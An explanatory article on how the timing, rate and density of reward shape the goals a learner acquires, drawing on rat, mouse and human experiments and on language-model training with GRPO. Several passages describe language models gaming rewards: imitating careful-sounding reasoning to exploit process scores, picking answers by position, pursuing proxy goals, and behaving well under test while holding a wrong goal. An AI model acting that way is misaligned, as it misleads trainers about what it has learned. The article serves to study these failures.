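# How the timing and density of reward shape what goals a learner acquires

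## What reward timing, reward density and an acquired goal are

In the study of learning, a reward is a signal that makes the behaviour before it more likely. For a rat, it is usually food. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, it is a number that a grader (a program, another model or a person) gives to something the model has written. Whoever runs the training decides how soon and how often the reward comes, and what earns it. These decisions affect how fast the learner improves, and may also affect what it comes to pursue.

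Suppose two copies of a language model practise the same five-step school mathematics problems. A grader gives the first copy 0.2 points for each correct step. The second copy gets one point only at the end, if its final answer is right. A flawless solution earns one point under either rule, but the second rule also gives a full point for a right answer reached through faulty steps, such as two mistakes that cancel out. Would the two copies acquire the same goal?

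Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran something close to this at the AI laboratory DeepMind. They compared a model that learned only from whether its final answers were right with a model that learned to imitate worked solutions written by people. The models had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5 and 22.3 per cent respectively. Among solutions that reached the right answer, human checkers found a faulty step in 19.8 per cent of the first model's and 11.4 per cent of the second's, though these two figures are rough because the checkers often disagreed. The models had learned to work differently, but faulty steps on familiar kinds of problem aren't enough to show a difference in goals.

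### Four quantities behind "sparse" and "delayed"

Writers on language models call the second copy's reward sparse, delayed, or both. These terms conflate four things that a trainer can vary separately: the delay before a reward, the rate at which rewards arrive, the share of correct responses that earn one, and whether the grader scores steps or only results.

Delay is the time, or the number of steps, between an action and the reward it earns. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured nutrition drink. Each press set off a one-second tone and then the drink, so the delay was about a second. For a language model, delay is more naturally measured in tokens, the words and word fragments it writes one at a time. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) estimates that an answer to an easy maths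 problem takes about 500 tokens. One set of coding agents averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 rounds of work before they received a single verdict on the result.

A delayed reward isn't necessarily a smaller one. Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, has a setting called the discount factor, which shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. At a setting of 0.99, a reward given at the end of a 500-token answer would count for less than one per cent of its value at the first token. But Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, report that nearly all language-model training uses a discount factor of exactly 1, so the reward counts in full for every token. A longer delay then only increases the number of tokens that might have been responsible for the reward.

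Reward rate is the number of rewards per unit of time. Manusky and colleagues moved their mice from a schedule on which a reward became available about every 15 seconds to one with a reward about every 30 seconds. This halved the number of drinks a mouse could get per minute, from four to two, but kept the one-second delay between a rewarded press and its drink. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a language model with 512 graded answers per update. A model that gets half of them right receives 256 rewards for correctness per update, while one that gets one in a hundred right receives about five, even if its answers are just as long.

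Psychologists use the term partial reinforcement for rewarding only some correct responses. The mice began on a schedule where every press of the right lever was rewarded. Later, a press that came too early earned nothing, although the movement was the same as in a rewarded press. A correct answer from a language model can also go unrewarded. The DeepSeek grader looked for the final result in a set format, such as inside a box, and a correct answer written elsewhere can receive no reward. Yang and colleagues describe another method that gives zero to any answer over a length limit, even if it is correct. The comparison with the mice is loose, because a model can learn to use the box and to be brief, while a mouse on a variable schedule cannot tell which press will be rewarded.

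For the mice, switching from rewarding every press to rewarding a press about twice a minute lowered both the reward rate and the share of presses rewarded, so an effect of the switch could come from either.

Finally, rewards can score either steps or results. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes T-maze experiments in which a rat runs down a corridor, takes the turn that a cue indicates and gets a reward at the end. Running well earns nothing by itself. In language-model work, the corresponding term is outcome reward, which means one score for the final result. Process reward means scores for the intermediate steps, which take a lot of work to collect. Uesato and colleagues had people read 1,560 solutions and mark the first serious mistake in each. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it counted as incorrect. A second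 model learned from those labels to score steps by itself.

Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between outcome reward and process reward. Outcome reward is simple to specify and gives a model few ways to exploit it, but a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Process reward gives finer guidance, but each added score is another thing the model can exploit. For example, a model may learn to imitate careful reasoning, with phrases like "therefore" and "it follows", without actually reasoning carefully.

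### How reward changes a language model

Reward comes late in a language model's training. In pre-training, engineers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Usually they then train it on example instructions with good responses. After that they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and the training method makes high-scoring answers more likely. DeepSeek skipped the middle stage when training its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and went straight from text prediction to rewards for correct answers and for the required format. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 updates.

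A language model can already produce many kinds of behaviour when it receives its first reward, and much of the effect of reward is to select among them. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) found that reinforcement learning made the most common answer among many attempts correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one attempt was correct.

*DeepSeekMath* also introduced the training method behind these results, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO. The method has the model answer one question several times and compares the answers with each other. Each answer gets a number called its advantage:

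advantage = (score of the answer − mean score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If the model writes four answers and only the first is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433, or 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25 ÷ 0.433, or −0.58. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. GRPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely, and it limits how much the model can change at once.

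This is blunt because every part of an answer gets the same value. A false start that the model later corrected still gets 1.73 if the answer is right, and nine good lines get −0.58 if they appear in a wrong answer with one slip. Over many questions, a pattern that turns up more often in right answers than in wrong ones gains on balance. It gains whether or not it helped, which is one way a learner can pick up something its trainers never meant to reward.

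The arithmetic also makes a rare success count for more. With two right answers out of four, each right answer gets an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. With one right answer out of sixteen, the group size that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the right answer gets 3.87 and each wrong one −0.26. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a recent practice of not dividing by the standard deviation, in which case one right answer out of four gets 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. With either method, if the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, the advantages are zero and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, there is no learning signal.

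Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a reward. Zhang defines an action's credit as the difference between the average reward when it is taken and the average reward when a different action replaces it, with everything else running on under the same conditions. For a maths answer, one can approximate this by cutting the text at some point and having the model continue from there many times. For an agent that works on websites or in other people's software, someone would also have to restore the outside world to its state at that point. Plain GRPO attempts none of this, so in a long task a wrong move in the third round of work gets the same penalty as dozens of correct moves after it.

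Process reward is one remedy. In *DeepSeekMath*'s version, a token's advantage is the sum of the adjusted scores for its own step and all later steps. If three steps have adjusted scores of 1, 1 and −1, tokens in the first step get 1, those in the second get 0 and those in the third get −1, so the penalty falls mostly on the faulty step. The model still doesn't change until it has finished its answers and the grader has scored them, so this reward is dense but not prompt, unlike the reward a mouse gets while it is still at the lever.

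### What counts as an acquired goal

An acquired goal is the result that a learner's behaviour keeps serving when circumstances change. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) calls a model's behaviour consistent with a goal in some setting if its behaviour there amounts to performing the corresponding task well. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or to have anything like a desire. "Wanting" need mean no more than this for the two copies of the maths model.

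Psychologists have long used the devaluation test to tell whether an animal's action is goal-directed or a habit. An animal performs a goal-directed action because it expects a certain result and currently wants it. A habit is triggered by the situation and continues even when the animal no longer wants the result. A rat that presses a lever for food looks the same in both cases. The test therefore makes the food undesirable after training has ended, to see whether the rat keeps pressing.

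Smith and Graybiel describe an early version by the psychologist Adams. Animals first learned to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, the experimenter paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until they developed an aversion to it. When the animals returned to the lever, which no longer delivered food, those with moderate training pressed less, while those trained far beyond the point of mastery kept pressing. Food had to be withheld in this last phase because an animal that still received it could learn on the spot that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and a drop in pressing would then be weak evidence of what it had known before.

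Manusky and colleagues used a gentler form of the test. They let each mouse drink its fill of either the flavour it had worked for or a different flavour as a control, then counted its lever presses for ten minutes without reward. Mice trained for two days on the 30-second schedule pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for, but mice trained for seven days pressed about as much after either flavour. The researchers then reversed the rule so that a drink came every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock. The mice with two days of training pressed less, while those with seven days kept pressing and so got fewer drinks.

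Experimenters can mistake goal-directed actions for habits if the devaluation is too weak, because an animal or a person may sensibly keep working for a reward that is still somewhat attractive, as Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation*. Long training does not reliably produce habits either. The review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many studies in which actions stayed sensitive to the value of their results even after extensive practice. Even when a habit does form, it is not a competing goal, so an overtrained mouse that presses for a drink it doesn't want has not come to want something else.

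Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose a devaluation test for a language-model agent. One copy of the agent would train briefly on rewarded responses, and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenters would then make one reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent it is worthless, and test both copies without feedback. They are cautious about what the behaviour alone would show, because a simple task has many possible solutions and because a language model, unlike a mouse, has absorbed plenty of text about habits. They would therefore add a control copy that receives a description of the training history but no training. If that copy behaves the same way, the result could come from the description alone.

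### Telling the intended goal from a proxy

Devaluation shows whether an action depends on the value of its result, but not which result the learner is pursuing when several have always occurred together. A proxy goal is something that accompanied reward in training and that the learner pursues instead of the intended goal. To find one, researchers look for a feature that accompanied reward throughout training, build situations in which the feature and the intended result do not occur together, and observe which one the learner pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with a video-game agent that had always found its coin at the right-hand end of the level.

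*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a language model trained by reward on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to pursue the answer's position. This kind of error can also occur without reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten worked arithmetic examples, each with exactly two unknown quantities, in which the computer asks the user for the missing values. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before answering.

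Such failures are called goal misgeneralization. The learner stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal that its trainers did not intend. An agent that bumps into walls when its surroundings change is not an example, because it has lost its competence. Shah and colleagues also require that the model be capable of the intended task in the new setting, so that a lack of ability isn't mistaken for a different goal.

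The reward collected in training is not enough to tell which goal a model has acquired. If the answer to a thousand questions is always A, a model that works out each answer correctly and a model that always picks A both earn a thousand points. GRPO uses only the scores, so two answers with the same score in the same group get the same advantage, however they were produced. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help. If anything, the reward favours the proxy of picking A, since a model that works out the answers will occasionally make mistakes. Shah and colleagues explain that when scores tie, the outcome depends on which solutions the network learns more readily and on chance, such as its random initial weights. Reward-seeking, which means aiming at whatever the model believes the grader rewards, is another goal that can earn full marks on these questions.

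Changing the situation is therefore necessary, but it can still leave the learner's goal uncertain. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that a system with the wrong goal may still behave well in a test when good behaviour is useful to it. The study therefore rearranges the agent's surroundings while keeping the task equally difficult, and also looks for information about the goal in the network's internal activity.

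Langosco and colleagues expect learners to settle on proxies that are easier to learn than the intended goal. A proxy can be easier to learn because it is denser, meaning that it gives the learner feedback more often. They present this link between density and proxies as an expectation, not a finding. Their example is evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love. By this reasoning, a reward that comes only at the end would leave a long period without reward, during which the learner could come to pursue a denser proxy. Rewards along the way might help prevent this, or might become the proxy themselves.

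## Experiments on delayed reward in animals and people

Psychologists have studied delayed reward in animals for more than a century. Most of their experiments measured how fast an animal learned or how often it responded. Only a few, all recent, tested whether the animal's behaviour still depended on wanting the reward.

### Slower learning and weaker responding

As the delay before a reward grows, animals usually learn more slowly and respond less. Psychologists call this decline a delay gradient. In *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement*, rats had two levers. Each press of one delivered food, either at once or after a delay, and the other did nothing. The rats came to prefer the food lever at every delay, but they learned more slowly when the food was delayed.

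Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, trained their rats before adding any delay, because a rat that is slow to learn can look like one that is unwilling to press. The rats pressed a lever about 15 times a minute for food that became available every 30 seconds on average. The researchers then added a delay between the press and the food, lengthening it by half a second after every four rewards, up to eight seconds. At a two-second delay, pressing had already fallen by more than half. At the longest delays, it was about a fifth of the rate of rats that still got their food immediately. The next day the delays went from long to short, and 18 of the 20 rats quickly started pressing again once the delay was down to a second or less.

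The rats recovered too quickly to have lost what they had learned. Coutureau and colleagues suggest that they pressed less because they were less sure that pressing had produced the food, or because they valued delayed food less.

Delaying reward reduces responding more when the delay is there from the start. Costa and Boakes (2007), in *Maintenance of responding when reinforcement becomes delayed*, found that rats first trained with immediate reward kept pressing after the delay increased to 20 seconds, while rats trained with that delay from the beginning never pressed much.

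Delay affects people too. Perez and Urcelay (2025), in *Delayed rewards weaken human goal directed actions*, describe three earlier experiments by the psychologist David Shanks in which people pressed a key to make something happen on a computer screen. The longer the delay between the key press and the result, the less they believed that the key press had caused it.

Delay is hard to study by itself because other things tend to come with it, such as a signal during the wait or a lower reward rate. In a 2010 review, *Delayed Reinforcement of Operant Behavior*, the psychologist Kennon Lattal asked whether the effect of delay can be separated from these, and found that it varies with the procedure. Coutureau and colleagues' procedure had a mild form of this problem, because a press during the delay restarted it and so postponed the food. But at delays of up to two seconds, the average rat caused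 only one or two restarts in about 155 presses, too few to explain the early drop.

In some tasks, a delay even helps. In one, a pigeon or rat chooses between an option that gives one portion of food and an option that gives the same portion and then lets the animal take the first option too. Both species learned to choose the option that gave them both portions when they had to wait 20 seconds for the first portion, but not when it came immediately.

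### Signals that fill the gap

A tone or light that starts with the response and lasts until the reward can prevent much of the harm from delay. In 1952 the psychologist Clark Hull used this to explain why experiments on delay had given such different results. If food repeatedly follows a tone, the tone itself becomes rewarding. The animal's next press produces the tone immediately, which strengthens pressing before the food arrives. Manusky and colleagues trained mice that heard such a tone during the one-second delay between their press and their drink.

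A signal can also help animals learn from delayed reward without becoming rewarding itself. In 1979 David Lieberman and colleagues found that rats could learn which way to turn in a maze, even when food was delayed, if a light or noise came straight after every turn. The signal followed both right and wrong turns, so the rats could not have used it to predict food. Lieberman and colleagues proposed that it marked the turn in memory, making the turn easier to connect with the food later. *Social Coordination Maintained by Progressive Delay of Coordination-Dependent Reinforcement* (2026) found that signals also affected how well partners kept up responses that earned a reward only when coordinated.

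The kind of signal Hull described could become a proxy goal, because it comes before every reward and the animal comes to find it rewarding.

### Devaluation tests after delayed reward

Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), in *Delayed rewards facilitate habit formation*, were the first to combine a delay with a devaluation test. Each rat pressed a lever in two settings. Every press earned a pellet at once in one setting, and a different kind of pellet 20 seconds later in the other. After six days of training, the rats ate their fill of one kind and could then press the lever, but pressing no longer earned anything. When full of the immediate pellets, they pressed less for them, but when full of the delayed pellets, they kept pressing much as before.

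Urcelay and Jonkman concluded that the rats had formed a habit with the delayed pellets but not with the immediate ones. The same rats worked under both delays, so differences in how eager the rats were cannot explain the result. The published data also include how much each rat ate beforehand, so other researchers can check that the devaluation was strong enough.

Perez and Urcelay then tried something similar with 290 people in three experiments. The participants played stockbrokers who bought shares in two made-up companies by pressing a different key for each. Each press cost one share and earned three. They traded for four minutes in each of two cities. After each purchase, a message named the company whose shares they had bought, immediately in one city and five seconds later in the other. They then learned that one company had crashed and the other was doing better, and went on trading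 with no messages and no labels on the keys.

In all three experiments, people pressed less during training in the city with late messages. In the first experiment, the typical counts for the last two-minute block were about 54 presses in that city and 89 in the other, converted back from the square roots that the researchers analysed.

The evidence from the devaluation test is weaker. The planned analysis found no statistically significant difference between the cities in how people reacted to the news in any of the three experiments taken alone. The researchers had recruited 198 people for the third experiment to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference, but they did not detect it. When they pooled all 290 people, the difference was significant. People favoured the healthy company in the city with immediate messages but not in the other. However, the pooled data include the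 two experiments that had prompted the third, and in the third people hardly favoured the healthy company. A further analysis, which allowed for differences between individuals, found the effect in the first and third experiments, but the researchers chose that analysis after looking at the data.

At the end of the second and third experiments, participants had to say which key had bought which company in each city. They averaged 1.24 out of 2 for the city with immediate messages and 0.96 for the city with delayed messages, so the delay seemed to leave people knowing less about what their actions did. However, people who knew more did not react more strongly to the news, which casts some doubt on the idea that poor knowledge caused the weak reaction.

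Perez and Urcelay explain their results with a theory that Perez had developed with the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. Economists usually treat a late reward as a smaller one, so that delay reduces the value of an action without affecting what the person knows about it. In the new theory, delay weakens the link between the action and the reward:

value of an action = r × size of the reward

Here r is the correlation a person experiences between how often they act and how often rewards arrive. The theory assumes that people hold recent actions and rewards in memory as a series of short time slots. A late reward falls into a later slot than the action that earned it, so the two match less well and r falls. If a crash cuts a share's value from 10 to 0, the value of pressing falls by 8 when r is 0.8. It falls by only 2 when r is 0.2, so the person then has less reason to change what they do.

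The size of the reaction cannot show which theory is right. If delay made a reward seem a quarter as large, a fall of 8 would also become a fall of 2. The knowledge scores are better evidence for a weakened link, because someone who merely dislikes waiting should still know which key does what.

### Learning less from late information

Impatience means preferring a reward because it comes sooner. Oliveira, Green and Myerson (2014) found that pigeons could be indifferent between 8 pellets immediately and 16 pellets after 10 seconds. A common formula for the value V of a delayed reward is V = A ÷ (1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay and k measures how impatient the animal is. If k is 0.1 per second, 16 pellets after 10 seconds are worth 16 ÷ (1 + 0.1 × 10), or 8 immediate pellets. An animal that learned less from late food could make the same choices even if it didn't mind waiting.

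To tell these apart, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026), in *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, delayed information about a reward but not the reward itself. In their two main studies, 226 people made repeated choices between pairs drawn from six colours or patterns. Each choice earned two sets of points, one shown immediately and the other after the next choice. Both sets counted equally towards a payment at the end of the session, so people's choices did not affect when they were paid.

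People nevertheless gave the immediate part 2.4 times the weight of the delayed part in the first study and 1.4 times in the second. Suppose one option is worth 12 points, with 8 shown at once and 4 later, and another is worth 14, with 5 shown at once and 9 later. If the immediate points count 2.4 times, the options score 23.2 and 21, so the worse one scores higher. At 1.4 times, they score 15.2 and 16, so the better one scores slightly higher. When the better option showed more of its points late and the worse one showed more of them early, people chose correctly 53 per cent of the time in the first study and 62 per cent in the second. When the better option showed more of its points early and the worse one showed more of them late, they chose correctly 88 and 77 per cent of the time.

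Cotet and colleagues calculated what it would have cost people to be impatient for good news, even though the money came later. In the first study, people lost an average of €1.73 on the pairs where early points were misleading and €0.64 on the pairs where they were helpful. For impatience to explain the difference, seeing a good number a few seconds early would have to be worth at least €1.09 to them, which is hard to believe. In the second study, participants also ranked the options by total points, and their rankings were closer to the order of the immediate points than to the order of the delayed ones. Impatience alone doesn't explain this, because someone who was only impatient could have ranked the totals correctly.

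The bias also appears when people learn by watching someone else choose. Another 57 people first watched 63 choices by an earlier participant. When their own turn came, they gave the immediate points about 1.8 times the weight of the delayed ones.

It is less clear how the bias arises. Cotet and colleagues fitted a model in which each new number moves a person's estimate part of the way towards it:

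new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (number seen − old estimate)

In the first study the average learning rate was 0.27 for immediate points and 0.14 for delayed points. If an estimate starts at 0 and the person keeps seeing the number 10, after ten sightings it reaches about 9.6 at the higher rate and 7.8 at the lower. If slower learning were the only cause, the bias should eventually shrink as both estimates approached 10, but it kept growing during the session. Some people may learn about immediate and delayed points equally well but give the delayed points less weight when they choose. Across all four studies, this underweighting model fit best for 82 of 263 people, slower learning alone for 34, both together for 59, and no bias for 88. The underweighting and slower-learning models are also hard to tell apart in data of this kind. The experiment is therefore better at ruling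 out impatience than at identifying the exact fault in learning.

These people's rankings suggest that they still wanted the highest total but were mistaken about which option gave it. Their choices alone could also suggest that they had acquired a proxy goal and were pursuing early points instead of total points, but a mistake is the simpler explanation.

### Whether delay produces habits

Urcelay and Jonkman's devaluation test showed that rats worked just as hard for delayed pellets when they wanted them less. A habit would explain this, but a rat that had never learned which pellet its lever delivered would behave the same way, as would a person who couldn't remember which key bought which stock.

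Too little learning can produce this result. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained rats for 2, 8 or 16 days on a schedule where food became available about once a minute, then let them eat their fill of it. Only the rats with 8 days of training pressed less afterward. The 16-day group may well have formed a habit, but the two-day group had hardly had time to. Since delay slows learning, six days with a 20-second delay may have left Urcelay and Jonkman's rats closer to Iguchi's two-day group than to the 16-day group. Not all animals show this early phase, however. Manusky and colleagues' mice passed the devaluation test after only two days on their 30-second schedule.

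Longer training could separate the two explanations. More practice should make the rats' pressing depend on the value of the food if late rewards have left them with too little learning, but it should make no difference, or strengthen the habit, if they have already formed one. Neither Urcelay and Jonkman nor Perez and Urcelay varied the amount of training. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, tested the idea that goal-directed control grows with practice, and that its growth depends on how closely rewards follow actions. They found that goal-directed control survived very long training on schedules that give a reward for a certain number of responses.

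Habit is an unlikely explanation in people. Perez and Urcelay's participants traded for only four minutes in each city. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people, including by training them for much longer than they needed.

A low response rate can also distort a devaluation test, because an animal that presses rarely has less room to cut back when it stops wanting the food. This probably did not affect Perez and Urcelay's results much, because people pressed at similar rates in the two cities in the final test. But they had pressed less in the delayed city during training, so they had fewer chances to learn what each key did. A low rate does not by itself indicate habit. Coutureau and colleagues' rats cut their pressing within a single session as the delay grew and resumed it the next day, as animals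 do when they are sensitive to the results of their actions.

Urcelay and Jonkman's second experiment suggests another explanation, which is that the rats attributed the food to their surroundings. During a 20-second wait, a rat may groom, explore or press again, but it is always in the same box, so the box is paired with the food more consistently than the lever press is. To weaken this association, the researchers put rats in the box just before each training session, with no lever and no food. These rats did press less for delayed pellets when they were already full of them. So a 20-second delay alone does not stop a rat from learning what its lever press produces. In *Hippocampal lesions facilitate instrumental learning with delayed reinforcement but induce impulsive choice*, delay impaired learning less in rats with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that helps animals learn about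 places, which fits the same explanation.

People can credit a delayed reward to the wrong action as well as to their surroundings. Perez and Urcelay's program accepted one press a second, so a participant could buy several more shares, in either company, before the message about the first purchase appeared. They acknowledge that this could have confused people about which key bought shares in which company.

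Training a language model with GRPO prevents only one of these two kinds of confusion, crediting the surroundings. GRPO compares answers to the same question, so whatever the question itself contributes to the score cancels out. It doesn't prevent crediting the wrong action, because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

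## Experiments on frequent, rare and intermittent reward

Experimenters can also keep the delay short and vary how often reward comes. They have then measured whether an animal stops working when it no longer wants the reward, and how long it keeps working after the reward stops coming.

### Rewarding responses and rewarding time

A schedule is the rule that decides which responses earn a reward. On a ratio schedule, reward depends on the number of responses. For example, each lever press might have a one-in-twenty chance of producing food, no matter when the last food came. On an interval schedule, reward also depends on time. Food might become available every 30 seconds on average, and the next press collects it. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, compare interval schedules to nectar, which runs out when an animal takes it and returns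 over time.

The earliest devaluation tests on rats that could press a lever freely all used interval schedules, and none found goal-directed action. Adams and Dickinson found it in 1981 with a ratio schedule. To test whether the schedule was the reason, Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) paired rats on the two kinds of schedule. They first gave each ratio rat the same chance of food per press as its interval partner. After devaluation, the ratio rats pressed less and the interval rats did not. The researchers then matched the number of rewards per minute instead and got the same result, even though the interval rats now pressed more slowly and so had a higher chance of food per press. Neither the reward rate nor the share of presses rewarded could therefore explain the difference. Several other laboratories have since found the same effect.

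Interval schedules also reward pausing, because the longer a rat waits, the more likely it is that food has become available. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) found that this is probably not why rats form habits on these schedules. They let hungry rats choose between two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when tested with only one lever. Other rats, which had a single lever on the same kind of schedule and received the second food without having to press for it, were not sensitive. Both groups earned more by pausing, but only the single-lever group seemed to form a habit.

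The remaining difference is how much an animal gains by working harder. On a ratio schedule, the reward rate is the response rate multiplied by the chance that a press pays. For interval schedules, a common formula is:

reward rate = response rate ÷ (t × response rate + a)

Here t is the average interval between rewards and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. Suppose t is half a minute and a is 1. A rat that presses 20 times a minute then earns 1.82 rewards a minute, and doubling its pressing to 40 raises this to only 1.90. On a ratio schedule that rewards one press in eleven, the same increase in pressing raises the rate from 1.82 rewards a minute to 3.64.

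Perez and Dickinson argue that this link between effort and reward keeps an action goal-directed. Perez and Urcelay later used this theory to explain the effects of delay. In the theory, r is the correlation between responding and reward. Suppose a rat presses 2, 4, 6 and 8 times in four successive periods. If it gets 1, 2, 3 and 4 rewards, r is 1. If it gets 1, 2, 1 and 2, as it might when the timing of rewards depends on a clock, r is 0.45.

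The theory also explains why long training can produce habits. As a rat's pressing becomes steadier, there is less variation for the rat to connect with changes in reward, so r falls. With two levers, r stays high because the rat keeps switching, so each lever has periods with no presses or rewards as well as periods with both. The theory includes a separate habit system, which gains strength when reward closely follows a response, whatever the value of r. The effects of the two systems add together, so a rat keeps pressing on an interval schedule even when r is low.

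Some evidence from people supports the theory. In a 2001 experiment by Phil Reed, people judged key presses more effective at producing a result on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, even when he matched the chance of reward or the reward rate. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate* (2020) found no difference in performance between two kinds of interval schedule that had the same correlation but different chances of reward per response. These studies measured beliefs and response rates but did not test whether people still wanted the result.

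### Reward rate and the total number of rewards

If a high correlation or close timing between pressing and reward builds goal-directed control, rich interval schedules should build it sooner than lean ones. Garr and colleagues found this in 2020 in rats trained with one lever. After moderate training, rats that could earn food about every 15 seconds were sensitive to devaluation, but rats that could earn it about every 45 seconds were not. The rats on the leaner schedule became sensitive after longer training. Garr and colleagues proposed that rats take longer to connect pressing with food on a lean schedule because more time typically passes between a press and the next food.

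In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) seemed at first to find the opposite. They trained 24 male rats for 15 days with two levers that appeared one at a time. One lever earned food pellets and the other earned vanilla-flavoured sugar water. For the rich group, a reward became available about every 15 seconds on either lever. For the lean group, the average interval rose over four days to 90 seconds. They then paired one of the two foods with lithium chloride until the rats developed an aversion to that food, and tested both levers without reward.

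The lean group pressed less on the lever for the food they now disliked, while the rich group pressed both levers about equally. When the levers delivered food again, both groups pressed less for the food that had made them ill, so the rich group had come to dislike it too.

Because both groups had spent the same time at the levers, the rich group had also earned about 1,400 rewards and the lean group only 470. In a second experiment with 24 new rats, Hu and colleagues swapped these totals by limiting the rich group's turns at each lever to about a minute and extending the lean group's to about 24 minutes. This time the rats pressed less for the disliked food, with no detectable difference between the groups.

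| Average interval between rewards | Total rewards in training | Pressing for the disliked food |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,400 | No significant drop |
| 90 seconds | 470 | Dropped |
| 15 seconds | 470 | Dropped |
| 90 seconds | 1,400 | Dropped |

Only the combination of a high reward rate and many rewards seemed to produce a habit. The evidence is modest, because each row of the table represents 12 rats, and the groups with equal totals come from separate experiments. Even within the first experiment, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much devaluation reduced their pressing (p = 0.09).

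The third experiment trained each rat at both reward rates. The rich lever delivered a pellet about every 15 seconds, for 235 in total, and the lean lever delivered one about every 90 seconds, for 700 in total. Half the rats then developed an aversion to the pellets. This devaluation made them press less than the other half on both levers, and the difference was larger on the rich lever. But relative to their pressing in training, they still pressed more on the rich lever than on the lean one.

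Hu and colleagues speculate that goal-directed control and habit both develop faster when rewards come more often. This would reconcile their results with those of Garr and colleagues. On a rich schedule, an animal would soon learn what its action produces, but would also form a habit sooner. On a lean schedule both would take longer, so an animal could fail an early devaluation test because it had not yet learned what its action produces, as may have happened with Iguchi's two-day rats. Even the rats on the lean schedule in Hu and colleagues' study had earned more rewards than the rats in the earlier study, which may have taken them past this stage.

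Some of the pressing that remained after devaluation may not have been habit. The devaluation was probably strong enough, because the rats had stopped eating the pellets by the end of the aversion training. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* points out that an animal may also press during such a test to check whether the lever still produces nothing.

Having two levers may have protected these rats from habit too, although Perez and Dickinson's theory does not easily explain how. In their simulations, an animal's memory covers only the last 400 seconds. A rat that spends 24 minutes with one lever would not remember the other, so switching could not keep r high. Hu and colleagues conclude that the theory would need to assume a longer memory.

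Unpredictable reward can also help preserve goal-directed control. Turner and Balleine (2024), in *Stimulus control of habits*, trained rats to press one lever during one signal and a second lever during another. In the last three sessions, pressing could earn food every time one signal appeared but only half the times the other appeared. Rats showed goal-directed control for the signal during which pressing could earn food only half the time. This fits poorly with the idea that rarer reward always favours habit.

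### Separating reward rate from delay

Reward rate and delay often change together. If food comes at the end of every 10-second tone, the delay from the start of the tone is 10 seconds and the rate is one reward per 10 seconds of tone. Extending the tone to 40 seconds quadruples the delay and cuts the rate to a quarter. Earlier studies kept the rate equal by giving food after only a quarter of the short tones. Mice then responded about equally to the short and long tones, which suggested that rate mattered and delay did not. But food was now also less likely to follow a short tone than a long one.

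Austen and Sanderson (2019), in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, avoided this by giving food at a point within the signal. They could then vary the delay alone by moving the food earlier or later in a signal of fixed length, or vary the reward rate alone by changing the signal's length while food still came at the same time after the signal began. When food came during every signal, delay affected how often mice put their heads into the food tray, but reward rate had no detectable effect.

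The mice did not have to do anything to get the food, and there was no devaluation test, so the result provides little direct evidence about goals. But it does suggest caution in interpreting the studies of rich and lean schedules. A rewarded press brings food immediately on either schedule, but on a lean schedule the unrewarded presses before it are further in time from the food. An apparent effect of reward rate may therefore be partly an effect of delay, although recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, suggest that the interval between rewards itself affects how much an animal learns from each one.

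Reward for language models usually works more like a ratio schedule than an interval schedule. A grader scores each answer regardless of when it comes, so twice as many correct answers earn twice as much reward. The fact that interval schedules tend to produce habits therefore gives little reason to expect that ordinary language-model training will do the same. A model trained with GRPO also stops learning from a question once all its answers to it are right, whereas a rat may go on forming a habit long after it has learned to press the lever.

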